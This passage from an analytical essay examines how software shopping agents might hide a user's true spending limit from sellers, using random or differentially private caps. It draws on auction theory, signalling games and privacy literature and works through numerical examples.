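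Riley and Zeckhauser also assume that the party who commits tells the other side. The user's lower cap therefore does not have to be secret, and it may work better if sellers know about it. A seller who knows that the agent won't pay more than $150 has no reason to try $170. The user only needs to hide the true limit of $200. Research on auctions mostly supports disclosing the reserve price, which is the worst price that the organiser will accept. Elyakime, Laffont and colleagues (1994), in *First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions with Secret Reservation Prices*, studied French timber auctions and showed that, in their model, sellers do better with a public reserve than a secret one. *On absolute auctions and secret reserve prices* explains the survival of secret reserves by differences in how well buyers learn from past data, which the standard theory leaves out.

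The better choice can depend on the seller's attitude to risk. A risk-averse seller will lower its price when it is unsure where the cap is, to avoid losing the sale. Suppose the cut can be anything up to $100, and costs again range evenly from $100 to $200. If the seller is so risk-averse that it quotes barely above its cost, the user keeps an average of $33.33, more than the $25 from the best fixed cap. With a risk-neutral seller, the same cut leaves the user only $8.33. Pricing software that handles thousands of sales is much closer to the risk-neutral case, since one lost sale barely affects total profit.

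Theory also gives secrecy only qualified support. Brisset and Naegelen, in *Why the Reserve Price Should Not Be Kept Secret*, found that a secret reserve can beat a public one in an ascending auction only if bidders are sufficiently risk-averse and the seller commits to the policy before learning its own valuation. Brisset, Cochard and Le Gallo (2015), in *Secret versus public reserve price in an "outcry" English procurement auction*, tested the idea with people in the setting relevant here, where suppliers compete to sell to a buyer who has a maximum price. When the lowest-cost supplier was only weakly risk-averse, the buyer paid less by announcing the best maximum. When that supplier was very risk-averse, theory predicted that secrecy would do better, but the two policies did equally well because the suppliers cut their prices less than predicted.

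Randomness can also be worthwhile when the seller likes risk. *Optimal Mechanism Design with Risk-loving Agents* (2018) proves that a randomised take-it-or-leave-it price is the best way to sell to a buyer who enjoys gambling. *Revenue Maximization with an Uncertainty-Averse Buyer* (2017) shows that a seller can charge cautious buyers more for a guaranteed purchase by offering a lottery alongside it. Neither result helps much with an ordinary shop, because the user can't observe its attitude to risk.

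A stronger reason to randomise is that the user may not know enough to choose a good fixed cap. Choosing $150 required knowing that costs were spread evenly between $100 and $200. Suppose the user knows only the range, and wants to limit how far they fall short of what the best cap in hindsight would have achieved. A fixed cap of $150 can leave them $50 short. If the seller's cost is $100, the user pays $50 more than necessary, and if it is just over $150, the user misses a purchase that could have left them almost $50 better off. If the software instead draws a cut between about $37 and $100, with the probability of each cut inversely proportional to its size, and the seller can read the result, the average shortfall is at most about $37 whatever the cost.

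*Distributionally Robust Optimal Auction Design under Mean Constraints* (2019) solves a related problem, in which an auctioneer plans for the worst distribution of bidders' valuations consistent with a known average. The auctioneer's best response is again to draw the reserve price at random. A random reserve protects against ignorance about the market, so a user who can look up typical headphone prices needs it less.

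A user may also want to complete a certain share of purchases. The theorem finds the cap with the highest average surplus and doesn't account for such a target. In the example with evenly spread costs, a fixed cap was best at every target, but this may not hold for other cost distributions. *Monopoly Pricing, Optimal Randomization and Resale* (Loertscher and Muir, 2020) shows that a monopolist gains from randomising only if revenue as a function of the quantity sold is non-concave, which roughly means that it can climb, level off and then climb faster again. A target for completed purchases works like a fixed quantity. If sellers' costs fell into two clusters, for example, choosing at random between a low cap and a high one might give a higher average surplus than any single cap with the same completion rate.

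The theorem covers one item at a time. *The power of randomness in Bayesian optimal mechanism design* (2010) gives an example with two items in which the best fixed price is $5.097 for either one. The seller can earn more by also offering a coin flip between them for $5.057, which attracts buyers who don't mind which they get. Hart and Reny note that economists have had a complete solution for one good for years but still lack a general solution for several. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an agent that bargains with one seller over a whole basket, though this doesn't mean that randomising the cap on the basket would help.

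Returning to an earlier seller creates another exception. In one of Riley and Zeckhauser's examples, a seller facing two buyers raises its expected profit from 44/64 to 47/64 of the highest possible valuation by keeping the option to return to the first buyer with a lower price. A shopping agent could do the same by refusing one shop, trying another, and then returning to the first with a higher offer. The improvement comes from planning the sequence of prices, so the agent doesn't need to draw its cap at random.

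### The best case for randomness

The most practical argument for a random cut applies when some sellers are strategic and others post prices. Suppose one seller in five is strategic, with a known cost of $120, and the other four post prices spread evenly between $100 and $200. The agent meets one seller per attempt and can't tell which kind it is.

With a plain $200 cap, the strategic seller takes the whole surplus and ordinary shops leave the user an average of $50, so the user's average surplus is $40 per attempted purchase. A fixed cut of d dollars lowers the strategic seller's price by d, which saves the user an average of 0.2d dollars per attempt. It also blocks purchases from ordinary shops whose prices are within d dollars of the limit, which loses the user an average of 0.004d² dollars per attempt. The net gain is greatest when d is $25, where the user gains $5 from the strategic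 seller and loses $2.50 on blocked purchases.

A random cut of up to s dollars, with s no larger than $40, gains the user 0.2s from the strategic seller. The blocked purchases cost the user s²/750, a third of the cost under a fixed cut of s dollars. At $40, the user gains $8 and loses about $2.13.

| Scheme | Strategic seller's price | Purchases completed | Gain per attempt over a plain $200 cap |
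|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cut of $25 | $175 | 80% | $2.50 |
| Fixed cut of $40 | $160 | 68% | $1.60 |
| Random cut of up to $40 | $160 | 84% | $5.87 |

The random cut gets a lower price from the strategic seller than the best fixed cut does, and it blocks fewer purchases from ordinary shops. Under the random cut, the agent still buys three times in four at a posted price of $170 and one time in four at $190.

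This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes that every seller responds to the cap. When the user faced only strategic sellers with unknown costs, the random cut did worse than the fixed cap because low-cost sellers raised their prices in the hope of a high draw. An ordinary shop keeps its price at $165 regardless of the cap, and the purchase goes through if the draw allows it. The strategic seller considers the whole range of possible caps before it sets a price, and the risk of losing the sale keeps it at $160. A random cut can therefore deter the strategic seller from raising its price while still allowing some ordinary purchases above $160.

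The result doesn't depend on the strategic seller's cost being a known $120. If the cost is instead equally likely to be anything from $100 to $200, the best fixed cut is about $17 and gains $1.67 per attempt, while the best uniform random cut ranges up to $25 and gains $2.50. The random cut's advantage is smaller than in the $120 example, but it remains even though a fixed cap would do better in this setting if every seller were strategic.

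*Screening when some agents are nonstrategic* (Severinov and Deneckere, 2006) studies a similar mixture, in which a monopolist faces some customers who are good at misrepresenting what they want and others who aren't. It finds that the skilled customers benefit from the presence of the others, as strategic sellers do here. If the user met only strategic sellers with a cost of $120, the user could set a fixed cap just above $120. But with ordinary shops in the mix, the user would lose too much by setting the cap that low, so the strategic seller can charge $175.

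Which scheme is better depends on how common strategic sellers are. If one in twenty sellers is strategic, the best random cut gains about $0.39 per attempt and the best fixed cut about $0.13, so neither helps much. The random cut is better until about 42% of sellers are strategic. Above that, a large fixed cut is better for the user because there are fewer ordinary purchases to lose. To choose between them, a designer would need data on what share of the sellers users meet are strategic.

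Misjudging the strategic seller's cost can also eliminate the gain from a random cut. If the seller's real cost is $160, a random cut of up to $40 leads it to charge $180 and lose half its sales. The user then loses about $0.13 per attempt compared with a plain $200 cap, while a fixed cut of $25 still gains $2.50. Reducing the maximum random cut to $20 raises its gain to about $3.47, which again beats the fixed cut. The largest safe maximum is half the gap between the seller's cost and the true limit, so a designer who isn't sure of the cost should choose a smaller maximum.

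Whether the seller can see the randomly drawn cap matters just as much. If the strategic seller in the original example can read the effective cap before it quotes, the best uniform random cut gains only about $1.88 per attempt, less than the fixed cut. A random cut is therefore a poor defence against a marketplace that runs the user's wallet, even though such a marketplace is one of the sellers most likely to learn the cap.

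Uniformly distributed cuts aren't the best choice either. Condorelli and Szentes (2020), in *Information design in the holdup problem*, analysed a buyer who can choose the distribution of their own valuation before a seller names a price. The buyer chooses one for which demand is unit-elastic, meaning that a higher price loses just enough sales to leave the seller no better off. The same idea applies to caps, although a random cut changes only what the agent will pay, not what the headphones are worth to the user. Suppose the effective cap is $200 half the time and otherwise falls between $160 and $200, so that the chance of a sale at price p is 40/(p − 120). The strategic seller then earns an average of $40 at any price in that range. If it charges $160, the user gains about $6.54 per attempt and the agent completes 90% of its purchases.

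But this seller is indifferent between $160 and $200, so the designer would have to make high caps slightly rarer for the seller to prefer $160. The scheme also shows the true limit in half of all draws, so it can reveal that limit just as clipped noise does.

If the software can tell the two kinds of seller apart, it can do better than all these schemes with fixed caps. A $200 cap for ordinary shops and a $160 cap for the strategic seller would gain $8 per attempt without blocking any purchases. AP2 already lets users restrict a mandate to listed payees, so an agent could carry two mandates with different maximums. The software would need evidence of which shops adjust their prices. It could, for example, compare the price quoted to the agent with the price shown to an anonymous visitor.

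## Allow for sellers who know that limits are disguised

The random cut did well in the last comparison because most shops kept their prices fixed. They may stop doing so once many customers use agents that disguise their limits. A seller who knows about the disguise can give less weight to the caps it sees, look for other clues, or change its price for everyone. A designer who tests a scheme against last year's prices will miss these responses.

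Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants*, measured how much such a response can matter by simulating 30 car-rental markets in which language models played the renters, their assistants and six sellers. Half the renters had an assistant that could help them book a car and cancel an unwanted add-on. With the sellers' terms frozen, the assistants cut their users' spending by $13.70 per day. When the sellers could change their terms, they raised the daily rate by about $4.40, and the saving fell to $8.70.

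These savings came from avoided fees and completed bookings, so the amounts are weak evidence about caps. But the comparison does show a problem with small pilots. A team that tries random caps on 1% of its users will measure something like the frozen-seller result, because sellers have little reason to respond to so few customers.

The size of the response is also hard to predict. Before running the markets, Huang and Xiao forecast the results with a simpler model built on measured behaviour. It correctly predicted that sellers would raise the daily rate, but it predicted that users would keep about two-fifths of their first-day saving, when they actually kept two-thirds. It also predicted that renters without assistants would pay $3.60 more per day, but the measured increase was about $0.40, too small to distinguish from zero.

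### Buyers who pose as less willing to pay

*Privacy Can Arise Endogenously in an Economic System with Learning Agents* (Ananthakrishnan, Ding and colleagues, 2024) analyses a game between buyers who may hide what they would pay and a seller who knows that they may. Each buyer places either a high or a low value on the item. Before seeing a price, the buyer sends a "high" or "low" signal, which could be anything the seller uses to guess that value. In the paper's example, a high-income shopper buys a cheaper water bottle to look less wealthy.

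Unlike an honest signal, a false one leaves both sides worse off, because the buyer goes without the better bottle and the seller loses the more expensive sale. The seller then sets its prices. With a probability that everyone knows, it uses the signals and can charge two different prices. Otherwise it ignores them and charges everyone the same. Finally, each buyer accepts or refuses.

Low-value buyers have no reason to lie. High-value buyers pose as low-value ones if the discount they expect is worth more than the cost of posing. But if too many of them pose, the seller stops trusting low signals and charges everyone the high price. Call the two values H and L, and the share of high-value buyers μ. The equilibrium probability that a high-value buyer poses is the highest one at which the seller still trusts a low signal:

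(1 − μ) × L / (μ × (H − L))

If the formula gives more than 1, every high-value buyer poses.

Suppose the values are $200 and $140, and 80% of buyers are high-value. A high-value buyer then poses as low-value with probability 28/48, or about 58%. Out of 300 buyers, 240 are high-value and 140 of those pose, so with the 60 low-value buyers the seller receives 200 low signals. Charging all 200 buyers $140 brings in $28,000. At $200, only the 140 posing buyers would buy, which also brings in $28,000. If any more buyers posed, the seller would do better to charge $200.

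When 50% of buyers are high-value, the formula gives more than 1, so every high-value buyer poses as a low-value one. The seller receives 300 low signals, 150 of them false. It still charges $140, because that brings in $42,000, while a price of $200 would bring in only $30,000.

The game leaves out the seller's cost of supply, but sellers with thin margins on their cheapest sales will tolerate much less disguise. If the headphones cost $120 to supply, as in the earlier examples, a sale at $140 earns the seller only $20. By the same reasoning, the seller would then trust low signals only if no more than about 8% of high-value buyers posed in the first case, and 33% in the second.

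### Who gains when the seller ignores signals

Buyers are better off with a seller who ignores signals only if that seller would charge everyone the low price. Leaving out supply costs again, this happens when half of buyers are high-value. Everyone pays $140, and high-value buyers keep $60. A seller who used signals would also charge everyone $140, but high-value buyers would first have paid to pose, so if posing costs $10, they would keep $50.

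When 80% of buyers are high-value, a seller who ignores signals charges everyone $200, and high-value buyers keep nothing. They do better with a seller who uses signals, because those who pose pay $140. After the $10 cost of posing, high-value buyers keep an average of about $29. Low-value buyers keep nothing in any of these cases, since they never pay less than the item is worth to them.

The $29 depends on a questionable step in the proof, where the seller's price responds to the probability of posing as if high-value buyers chose that probability together. A buyer acting alone would always pose, because it costs $10 and saves $60. If they all posed, the sewould go back to charging $200. Because nothing holds buyers to posing 58% of the time, the seller would have to quote $200 to five in six of the people who sent a low signal. The average saving from posing would then only just cover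 its $10 cost, and high-value buyers would keep nothing on average.

A provider of agent software could show the restraint that individual buyers lack, because it can set the amount of disguise for all its users. But competing providers would have the same problem as individual buyers, since each would gain by disguising its users' limits a little more than the others did.

The seller also has a reason to ignore signals. With 80% high-value buyers, it earns $48,000 from 300 customers if it ignores them. If it always uses them, it earns the same amount minus whatever the false signals cost it. It does best by making a binding promise to use signals only some of the time, so that buyers gain nothing by posing. If posing costs a buyer $10 and the discount is $60, the seller can use signals one time in six. Buyers then signal honestly, and the seller earns an average of $49,400.

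An agent can understate a limit in conversation with almost no effort. As the effort of posing falls towards zero, the share of sales in which the seller can use signals without encouraging buyers to pose also falls towards zero. In this model, easy disguise therefore pushes sellers towards charging everyone the same price, which helps high-value buyers only if that price is low.

A seller who can't make a binding promise can instead build a reputation, if buyers can see what it charged earlier customers. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues suggest that buyers could pool this information themselves or rely on an auditor. They show that a seller who only tries to respond well to the signals it receives will earn less than one who also considers how its prices affect later buyers' signals. An agent provider already sees the quotes its users receive, so it could keep a record of what each seller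 charges.

### Why a lowered cap is different from a false signal

A buyer who poses and is still quoted $200 can pay it, and loses only the cost of posing. An agent with an effective cap of $140 has to refuse a quote of $180, even if the user would gladly have paid it. Lowering the cap is therefore a more expensive disguise than any in the game.

It also makes the cap harder for a seller to dismiss. In the first example, the seller could profitably charge $200 to people who sent low signals because 140 out of 200 would pay. If all 200 had enforced caps of $140, none could pay $200, and the seller would have to charge $140 however many it suspected of hiding a higher limit.

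A seller's suspicions start to matter when the cap isn't final. If the user signs a higher mandate after a refusal, or the agent tries again with a newly drawn cap, the first cap was closer to an opening bid. So is a limit that the agent merely states while bargaining. Suspicion also matters for later sales, because a seller who sees a cap of $177 and knows that the software subtracts $20 on average can put the true limit at roughly $197 and remember it.

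Disguising the cap also leaves other clues in place. Alavi and Nozari point out that what a buying agent writes to a seller depends on how the user described themselves to the agent. A seller who no longer trusts caps can study the agent's messages more closely.

### How noise changes prices and behaviour

A seller who receives noisy information has to allow for errors even when the information is correct. In *The Limits of Price Discrimination Under Privacy Constraints*, Fallah, Jordan and colleagues (2024) studied a seller who sets a separate price for each group of customers, such as the residents of one zip code. A privacy mechanism usually shows the seller the true mix of high-value and low-value customers in the group, but sometimes shows a random mix instead. The seller can't tell which mix it has been shown.

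Across all the ways of dividing customers into groups, this noise lowers both the highest and the lowest profit the seller can make. It raises the worst outcome for customers but can also lower their best one. More noise doesn't always strengthen these effects.

The same noise can help or hurt, depending on the gap between the two values. Suppose a mechanism shows a random mix 20% of the time, and the seller initially thinks every mix is equally likely. If customers value the headphones at either $200 or $140, the seller charges $200 when it expects more than 70% of them to be high-value. Without noise, it would charge $200 to a group with 72% high-value customers. With noise, a seller who sees 72% expects only 67.6%, so it charges $140.

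Now suppose the values are $200 and $60. Charging $200 is more profitable when the seller expects more than 30% of customers to be high-value. Without noise, a group with 28% high-value customers would pay $60. With noise, the seller expects 32.4% and charges $200, so most of the group buys nothing. If the random mix appears more than 60% of the time, the seller ignores the information and charges everyone $140 in the first case and $200 in the second.

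The customers in this model don't react to the noise, but *The Strange Case of Privacy in Equilibrium Models* (Cummings, Ligett and colleagues, 2015) studies shoppers who can. A shopper first decides whether to buy a product. An advertiser then sees a record of that decision, which has a known probability of being wrong, and chooses between a good offer, such as a low-interest credit card, and a worse one. The advertiser wants to make the good offer to one type of customer, and people who value the product highly are more likely to be that type. Shoppers therefore want to look like keen buyers, which is the opposite of what a user hiding a cap wants.

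In the paper's main example, the shopper's value for the product is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the probability that the shopper is the type the advertiser wants equals that value. The good offer is worth 1 to every shopper. If the record is always correct, everyone buys the product, even people who hardly want it, to get the good offer. The advertiser then learns nothing from a record of a purchase and still thinks the shopper is 50% likely to be the right type.

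If the record is wrong one time in four, buying is a less reliable way to get the offer, so the quarter of shoppers who value the product least stop buying it. A record of a purchase then raises the advertiser's estimate to 57.5%, so the noisier record is more informative. If shoppers had ignored the offer and bought only when the product was worth its price, the noise would have lowered the estimate from 75% to 62.5%, as a designer would expect.

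Something similar could happen with caps. A user whose real limit is $200 may authorise only $160 if they know that the marketplace sees the exact cap. If the marketplace promises to add noise, the same user may enter $200. The noisy cap can then reveal more about the user's real limit than the exact one would have. The formal privacy guarantee would still hold, because it limits what the output reveals about the number entered, not how candid users are when they enter it.

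Shoppers can also lose the good offer if there is too much noise. Suppose the advertiser makes this offer only to people who seem at least 55% likely to be the right type. People with a recorded purchase qualify if the record is wrong a quarter of the time, but nobody qualifies if it is wrong more than 40% of the time, and shoppers are then worse off on average.

### When hiding purchases hurts other buyers

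One customer's disguise can also raise the price for others. *Who Benefits From Online Privacy?* by Conitzer, Taylor and Wagman, later published as *Hide and seek* (2012), considers a monopolist who sells the same product to the same customers twice. The seller recognises people who bought the first time and can charge them a different price the second time, unless they hide their earlier purchase. The seller can't commit to its second price in advance.

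Suppose customers' limits are spread evenly from $0 to $200, the product costs nothing to supply, and customers care equally about both purchases. If hiding is free, everyone who buys also hides. The seller charges $100 in each round. Over the two rounds, the seller earns an average of $100 per customer, and customers keep an average of $50.

If nobody can hide, customers know that buying now will mark them as willing to pay more later, so the seller has to offer a first price of $60 to get them to buy. In the second round, it charges returning customers $120 and newcomers $60. Customers keep an average of $65, and the seller's profit falls to $90.

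Free hiding therefore leaves customers worse off as a group. Each regular customer gains by hiding because they get the newcomers' price, but when many regulars hide, the seller has less reason to keep that price low and raises it for everyone. Customers do best when hiding costs about $57. The seller then keeps its two second-round prices close enough together that nobody hides, and customers keep an average of about $69.

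The result depends on customers thinking ahead. If they bought whenever the price was within their limit, the seller would not need to tempt them. By the same arithmetic, it would charge about $114 in the first round, and customers would keep an average of $45, less than they keep when hiding is free. An agent that accepts any price within its cap behaves this way, so its user would still benefit from hiding past purchases. But an agent that considers how today's purchase affects tomorrow's price might not need to hide them.

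### Secret limits in real auctions

Online auctions offer some evidence from real markets, because sellers there have hidden their limits for years. On eBay, a seller can announce a minimum bid or set a secret reserve price. In *Public versus Secret Reserve Prices in eBay Auctions*, Katkar and Reiley (2007) auctioned 50 matched pairs of Pokémon cards. One card in each pair had a low minimum bid and a secret reserve, and the other had a public minimum bid equal to that reserve. Secret reserves made the cards less likely to sell, lowered their expected price and kept serious bidders away.

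A seller's secret reserve price works like a buyer's hidden cap, since both block a deal at the wrong price without revealing the limit to the other side. But bidding takes time, and bidders may avoid an auction where that time could be wasted. Sellers may likewise avoid quoting to an agent with a hidden cap. This risk is small for an automated shop, which loses almost nothing by quoting a price, and greater for a builder who has to visit the house first.

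Auctions also differ in that rival bidders can push the price well above the reserve, so knowing the reserve is worth less to a bidder than knowing the cap is to a seller who faces the buyer alone. The reserves in the experiment were also fixed amounts. The experiment is therefore more useful to a designer for judging the sales that could be lost through secrecy than for predicting the prices that a random cap would achieve.

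*Reserve Price Signaling With Public Information* (2026), a study of a large online car auction platform, estimates that secret reserves would raise both sellers' gains and the chance of a sale. Bidders infer something about a car's quality from a public reserve, and this distorts the reserves that sellers choose. A shopper's cap carries no information about the quality of the headphones, so a user has no such distortion to avoid.

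Limits set by buyers are a closer match, as in the experiment by Brisset and colleagues that found no advantage in secrecy. *Setting Reserve Prices in Repeated Procurement Auctions* (Atmaca, Camboni and colleagues, 2025) studied Russian public bodies that bought gasoline between 2011 and 2013 and announced the most they would pay. A buyer's earlier contracts with a supplier affected the maximum it set in later auctions that the same supplier won. A shopper's cap could shift similarly, for example if the user bases it on what a familiar shop charged last time, and noise would then disguise a limit that the seller had already influenced.

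## Set the amount of noise with differential privacy

The designer decides how much a seller may learn about the true limit from the cap, and a formula from differential privacy gives the amount of noise. The designer doesn't have to guess how a strategic seller will set its price, as they would with uniform cuts.

Researchers developed differential privacy for publishing statistics about many people without exposing any one of them. Hsu, Gaboardi and colleagues (2014), in *Differential Privacy*, give the standard definition. Take two databases that are identical except for one person's record, and a program that adds some randomness before it publishes a result. The program is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results:

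Pr[result in S, first database] ≤ e^ε × Pr[result in S, second database]

The condition must also hold with the databases swapped. Here e is about 2.718 and ε is epsilon. At epsilon 0, the person's record has no effect on the result. At epsilon 1, it can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely, and at epsilon 0.05, at most 5% more likely.

The same ratio limits what an observer can conclude. Suppose a seller thinks a user's limit is equally likely to be $180 or $200, and then sees a cap whose noise protects the difference at epsilon 1. For any value of the noise, the seller can then be at most 73% sure of either figure. At epsilon 0.05, it can be at most 51% sure. This holds whatever else the seller knows, including exactly how the software draws its noise, so the method doesn't have to be secret.

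The definition doesn't say which epsilon to choose. Hsu and colleagues found published work using values from 0.01 to 7, often with no explanation.

### Why the standard form fails for a single cap

A database can often give strong privacy with little noise because each person hardly affects the result. In Hsu and colleagues' example, a study publishes the proportion of smokers in a group. With 1,000 people, changing one record moves that proportion by at most a tenth of a percentage point, so a small random error hides the change. A spending cap is one person's number and isn't averaged with anyone else's.

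Local differential privacy covers this situation. *Metric-based local differential privacy for statistical applications* (2018) explains that users in this model disguise their own data before sending it to whoever collects it. For a cap, software acting for the user would add the noise before the number reaches a seller or marketplace. The guarantee then has to hold for any two limits the user could have.

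The noise usually comes from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. Its width is set by a scale, b. The average absolute error is b dollars, and the chance of an error larger than t dollars in either direction is e^(−t/b). To reach a given epsilon, the designer sets b to the largest difference to be hidden divided by epsilon.

If limits can be anything from $0 to $1,000, the largest difference is $1,000, so epsilon 1 needs noise with a scale of $1,000. A user with a $200 limit would then get a cap below zero 41% of the time and above $1,000 another 22% of the time. The software could replace these with $0 and $1,000, but then 63% of that user's caps would be either $0 or $1,000. The agent could buy nothing one day and spend $800 over the user's limit the next.

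The problem gets worse if there is no maximum on the cap a user can set. *Price of Privacy in the Keynesian Beauty Contest* (Elzayn and Schutzman, 2019) points out that no finite amount of ordinary noise can hide values that may be arbitrarily far apart. For example, $1,000 of noise doesn't stop anyone from telling a $200 cap from a $2 million one.

### Hiding only nearby limits

*Geo-Indistinguishability* (Andrés, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) addresses the same difficulty in location privacy. Suppose someone in Paris wants a list of nearby restaurants without revealing exactly where they are. Standard differential privacy would require that any change in the person's location hardly affect what the service sees, which would make the list useless. The paper proposes strong protection between nearby places and weaker protection between distant ones, so the service can tell that the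 person is in Paris and not London, but not which part of Paris.

The general version is called metric privacy because it depends on a metric, or measure of distance. *Matching Under Metric Privacy* (2026) summarises it as protecting precise values while allowing coarser information to be disclosed. *A Decade of Metric Differential Privacy* (Xie, Yu and colleagues, 2025) surveys its use with locations, text, images and speech. For spending caps, the natural distance is the difference in dollars.

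Laplace noise gives this kind of protection without any changes. The likelihood of a particular noisy cap falls by a factor of e for every b dollars between it and the true limit. Moving the true limit by d dollars changes that distance by at most d, so it changes the likelihood by a factor of at most e^(d/b). For two limits d dollars apart, therefore:

epsilon = d / b

With a scale of $20, limits $20 apart have an epsilon of 1. Limits $5 apart have an epsilon of 0.25, so no cap is more than 1.28 times as likely under one as under the other. Limits $100 apart have an epsilon of 5, so the ratio can reach 148, which is almost no protection. The seller can usually tell a $200 limit from a $100 one, but has much more trouble telling a $200 limit from a $180 one.

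Andrés and colleagues suggest that users state the distance they care about and the level of privacy they want within it. For a cap, this might be "$20 at epsilon 1". The software divides the distance by epsilon to get the scale of the noise.

### Noise that never raises the cap

A noise scale of $20 is much more practical than $1,000, but half of all draws still put the cap above the true limit. Lowering those caps to the user's limit would reveal it, as explained earlier, because that uses the secret as the bound. Clipping at a public bound is safe because the bound is the same for everyone, as *Observations on the Bias of Nonnegative Mechanisms for Differential Privacy* (2021) shows for negative results replaced with zero.

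The software could instead redraw the noise until the cap falls below the limit. With a scale of $20 and a limit of $200, 63% of these caps would be between $180 and $200, and anyone who saw one would know that the limit was above $180. *The Bounded Laplace Mechanism in Differential Privacy* (2018) shows that even when the bounds are public, redrawing usually breaks the guarantee unless the designer increases the noise.

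Noise that only lowers the cap can't satisfy the definition given so far. If a user with a $180 limit never gets a cap above $180, a seller who sees a $185 cap can rule that limit out. The only exception is a cap that never exceeds the lowest limit any user might have, which would be too low to be useful.

*The Privacy-preserving Padding Problem* (Case, Honaker and Movahedi, 2021) analyses this conflict using the example of a host who tells the butler how many dinner guests to expect. A would-be murderer may intercept the message, so it mustn't reveal whether a particular guest is coming. But the number must never be too low, or there won't be enough food, so the host can only add to the true count. A cap needs noise that only subtracts, and the paper's results apply to both kinds of noise.

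Their solution is to allow a small probability of failure, called delta:

Pr[cap in S, first limit] ≤ e^ε × Pr[cap in S, second limit] + δ

Setting delta to zero gives the original definition, called pure differential privacy. With a delta of 0.01, the guarantee can fail in up to 1% of draws.

To build a one-sided cap, the software can subtract m dollars from the true limit, add Laplace noise, and lower any result that is still above the limit to the limit. The choice of m decides how often this last step happens. Compare a user's limit with one that is d dollars lower. A user with the lower limit could never get a cap above it, so delta has to cover the chance that the user with the higher limit does. This happens when the noise exceeds m − d, which has probability:

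½ × e^(−(m − d)/b)

Setting this equal to delta and solving for m gives:

m = d + b × ln(1/(2δ))

Caps below the lower limit still satisfy the e^(d/b) ratio, so epsilon remains d/b. The average cut is almost exactly m, because the noise averages zero and the final clipping rarely happens.

At epsilon 1 and delta 0.01, hiding $20 differences requires b = $20. The average cut is then 20 + 20 × ln(50), or about $98, which reduces a $200 limit to an average cap of about $102. Hiding $5 differences requires b = $5, so the average cut is about $25 and the average cap is about $175.

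| Price of the item | Chance of a blocked purchase, hiding $20 differences | Chance of a blocked purchase, hiding $5 differences |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 46% | Almost zero |
| $150 | 96% | 0.3% |
| $170 | 98% | 17% |
| $180 | 99% | 80% |

These chances are for a user with a $200 limit and a seller who doesn't change its price. If ordinary shops' prices are spread evenly between $100 and $200, the agent completes 11% of purchases when it hides $20 differences and 75% when it hides $5 differences.

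### Looking for a cheaper version

A better choice of noise makes the average cut slightly smaller. Case and colleagues remove both tails of the Laplace distribution instead of lowering excessive caps to the limit, so the cut is never negative and never more than twice its average. For $20 differences, their formula gives an average cut of about $89 instead of $98. The chance of being blocked falls to 29% for a $100 purchase, but only to 93% for a $150 purchase. *Privacy and Utility Tradeoff in Approximate Differential Privacy* (2018) explains that removing the tails helps because ordinary Laplace noise produces very large errors too often to be optimal once the definition allows a small delta. A simpler, more cautious formula in *Privately Estimating a Gaussian* (2022) would cut about $112.

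No other one-sided noise that hides $20 differences at epsilon 1 and delta 0.01 could fix the problem at $150. One-sided noise never raises a cap above the true limit, so someone with a $150 limit never gets a cap above $150. The guarantee therefore allows someone with a $160 limit to get one at most 1% of the time. For a $180 limit, the maximum is 2.7 times that 1%, plus another 1%, or 3.7%. The same step gives 11% for a $200 limit, so the cap must block a $150 purchase at least 89% of the time for someone with that limit.

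A designer can reduce the cut by accepting a larger delta. Raising delta from 0.01 to 0.1 lowers the average cut for $20 differences from $98 to $52. But even 0.01 is high compared with the one in a million that Case and colleagues use in their examples. With a delta of one in a million, the average cut would be $282, more than the $200 limit itself.

A larger delta may be reasonable here because a failure usually reveals only a minimum for the limit. A seller who sees a cap of $184, for example, learns that the limit is at least $184. With the clipped version, the cap equals the true limit in about 0.4% of draws, but a seller who sees only one cap can't be sure that it does. Case and colleagues' version avoids these exact matches. By the same measure, a uniform cut of up to $40 has an epsilon of zero but a delta of 0.5 for limits $20 apart.

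The $98 cut also creates little uncertainty for its size. A seller who knows the method can add $98 to the cap it sees and estimate the true limit with an average error of only $20. Elzayn and Schutzman measure privacy by how accurately an observer can guess a private number. By that measure, at epsilon 1 and delta 0.01, the user gives up $4.91 of spending power for every dollar of average error in the seller's estimate. The ratio is the same for hiding $5 differences, so a $25 cut leaves the seller wrong by about $5 on average.

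The right distance also depends on the purchase, because hiding $20 differences makes little sense for a $20 lunch. The software can choose the distance from public information, such as typical prices for headphones, but if it used the user's own limit, the amount of noise would be another clue to that limit. A designer could also measure distance in percentages. Hiding 10% differences at the same epsilon and delta would typically reduce a $200 limit to about $125 and a $20 limit to about $12.50.

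Prices in whole cents also need some care. Andrés and colleagues warn that limited computer precision can weaken the guarantee and show how to adjust for it. Case and colleagues describe a version that draws whole numbers directly, which would suit a cap stored in cents.

All these figures are for a single noisy cap. Each new noisy cap drawn from the same true limit gives the seller more information and weakens the guarantee.

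### What the guarantee means for prices

A user is more likely to care about the price than about epsilon, and the pure guarantee bounds how much the user's true limit can change the expected price. If the seller sees only the noisy cap and knows nothing else about this user, the true limit can affect the price only through that cap. Hsu and colleagues show that when an event depends on someone's data only through a differentially private result, that data can change the event's expected cost by a factor of at most e^ε, provided the cost, like a price, is never negative.

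At epsilon 1, the factor is 2.7. If a seller would offer someone with a $180 limit an average price of $130, it could offer someone with a $200 limit an average of $353 without breaking the guarantee. That bound is above the second user's limit, so it offers no practical protection. At epsilon 0.05, the second user's average price could be at most about $137.

That stronger bound needs much more noise. For limits $20 apart, an epsilon of 0.05 requires a noise scale of $400. With two-sided noise, a $200 limit would produce a cap below zero 30% of the time and above $300 another 39% of the time. One-sided noise with a delta of 0.01 would have to lower the cap by more than $500 on average, even in Case and colleagues' more efficient version.

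The bound is tighter if the seller never charges less than a known price, such as its $120 cost, because the same factor then applies only to its margin. In the epsilon 1 example, the first user's average price of $130 includes a $10 margin, so the second user's margin could average at most $27 and the price at most $147. But if the first user's average price is $150, the bound on the second user's average price rises to about $202 and is useless again.

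With one-sided noise, delta also raises the bound on the average price slightly. If the seller never asks for more than $200, a delta of 0.01 can raise it by up to $2.

Multiplying a probability by 2.7 also matters less when the probability is small. Hsu and colleagues point out that differential privacy protects best against events that would be unlikely anyway, such as a genome leaking from a study, but high prices may not be rare. If a seller charges more than $170 to 30% of people with a $180 limit, then at epsilon 1 it could charge more than $170 to as many as 74% of people with a $200 limit. The figure is below 2.7 times 30% because the guarantee also limits how much rarer the lower prices can become.

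### Paying the noisy number

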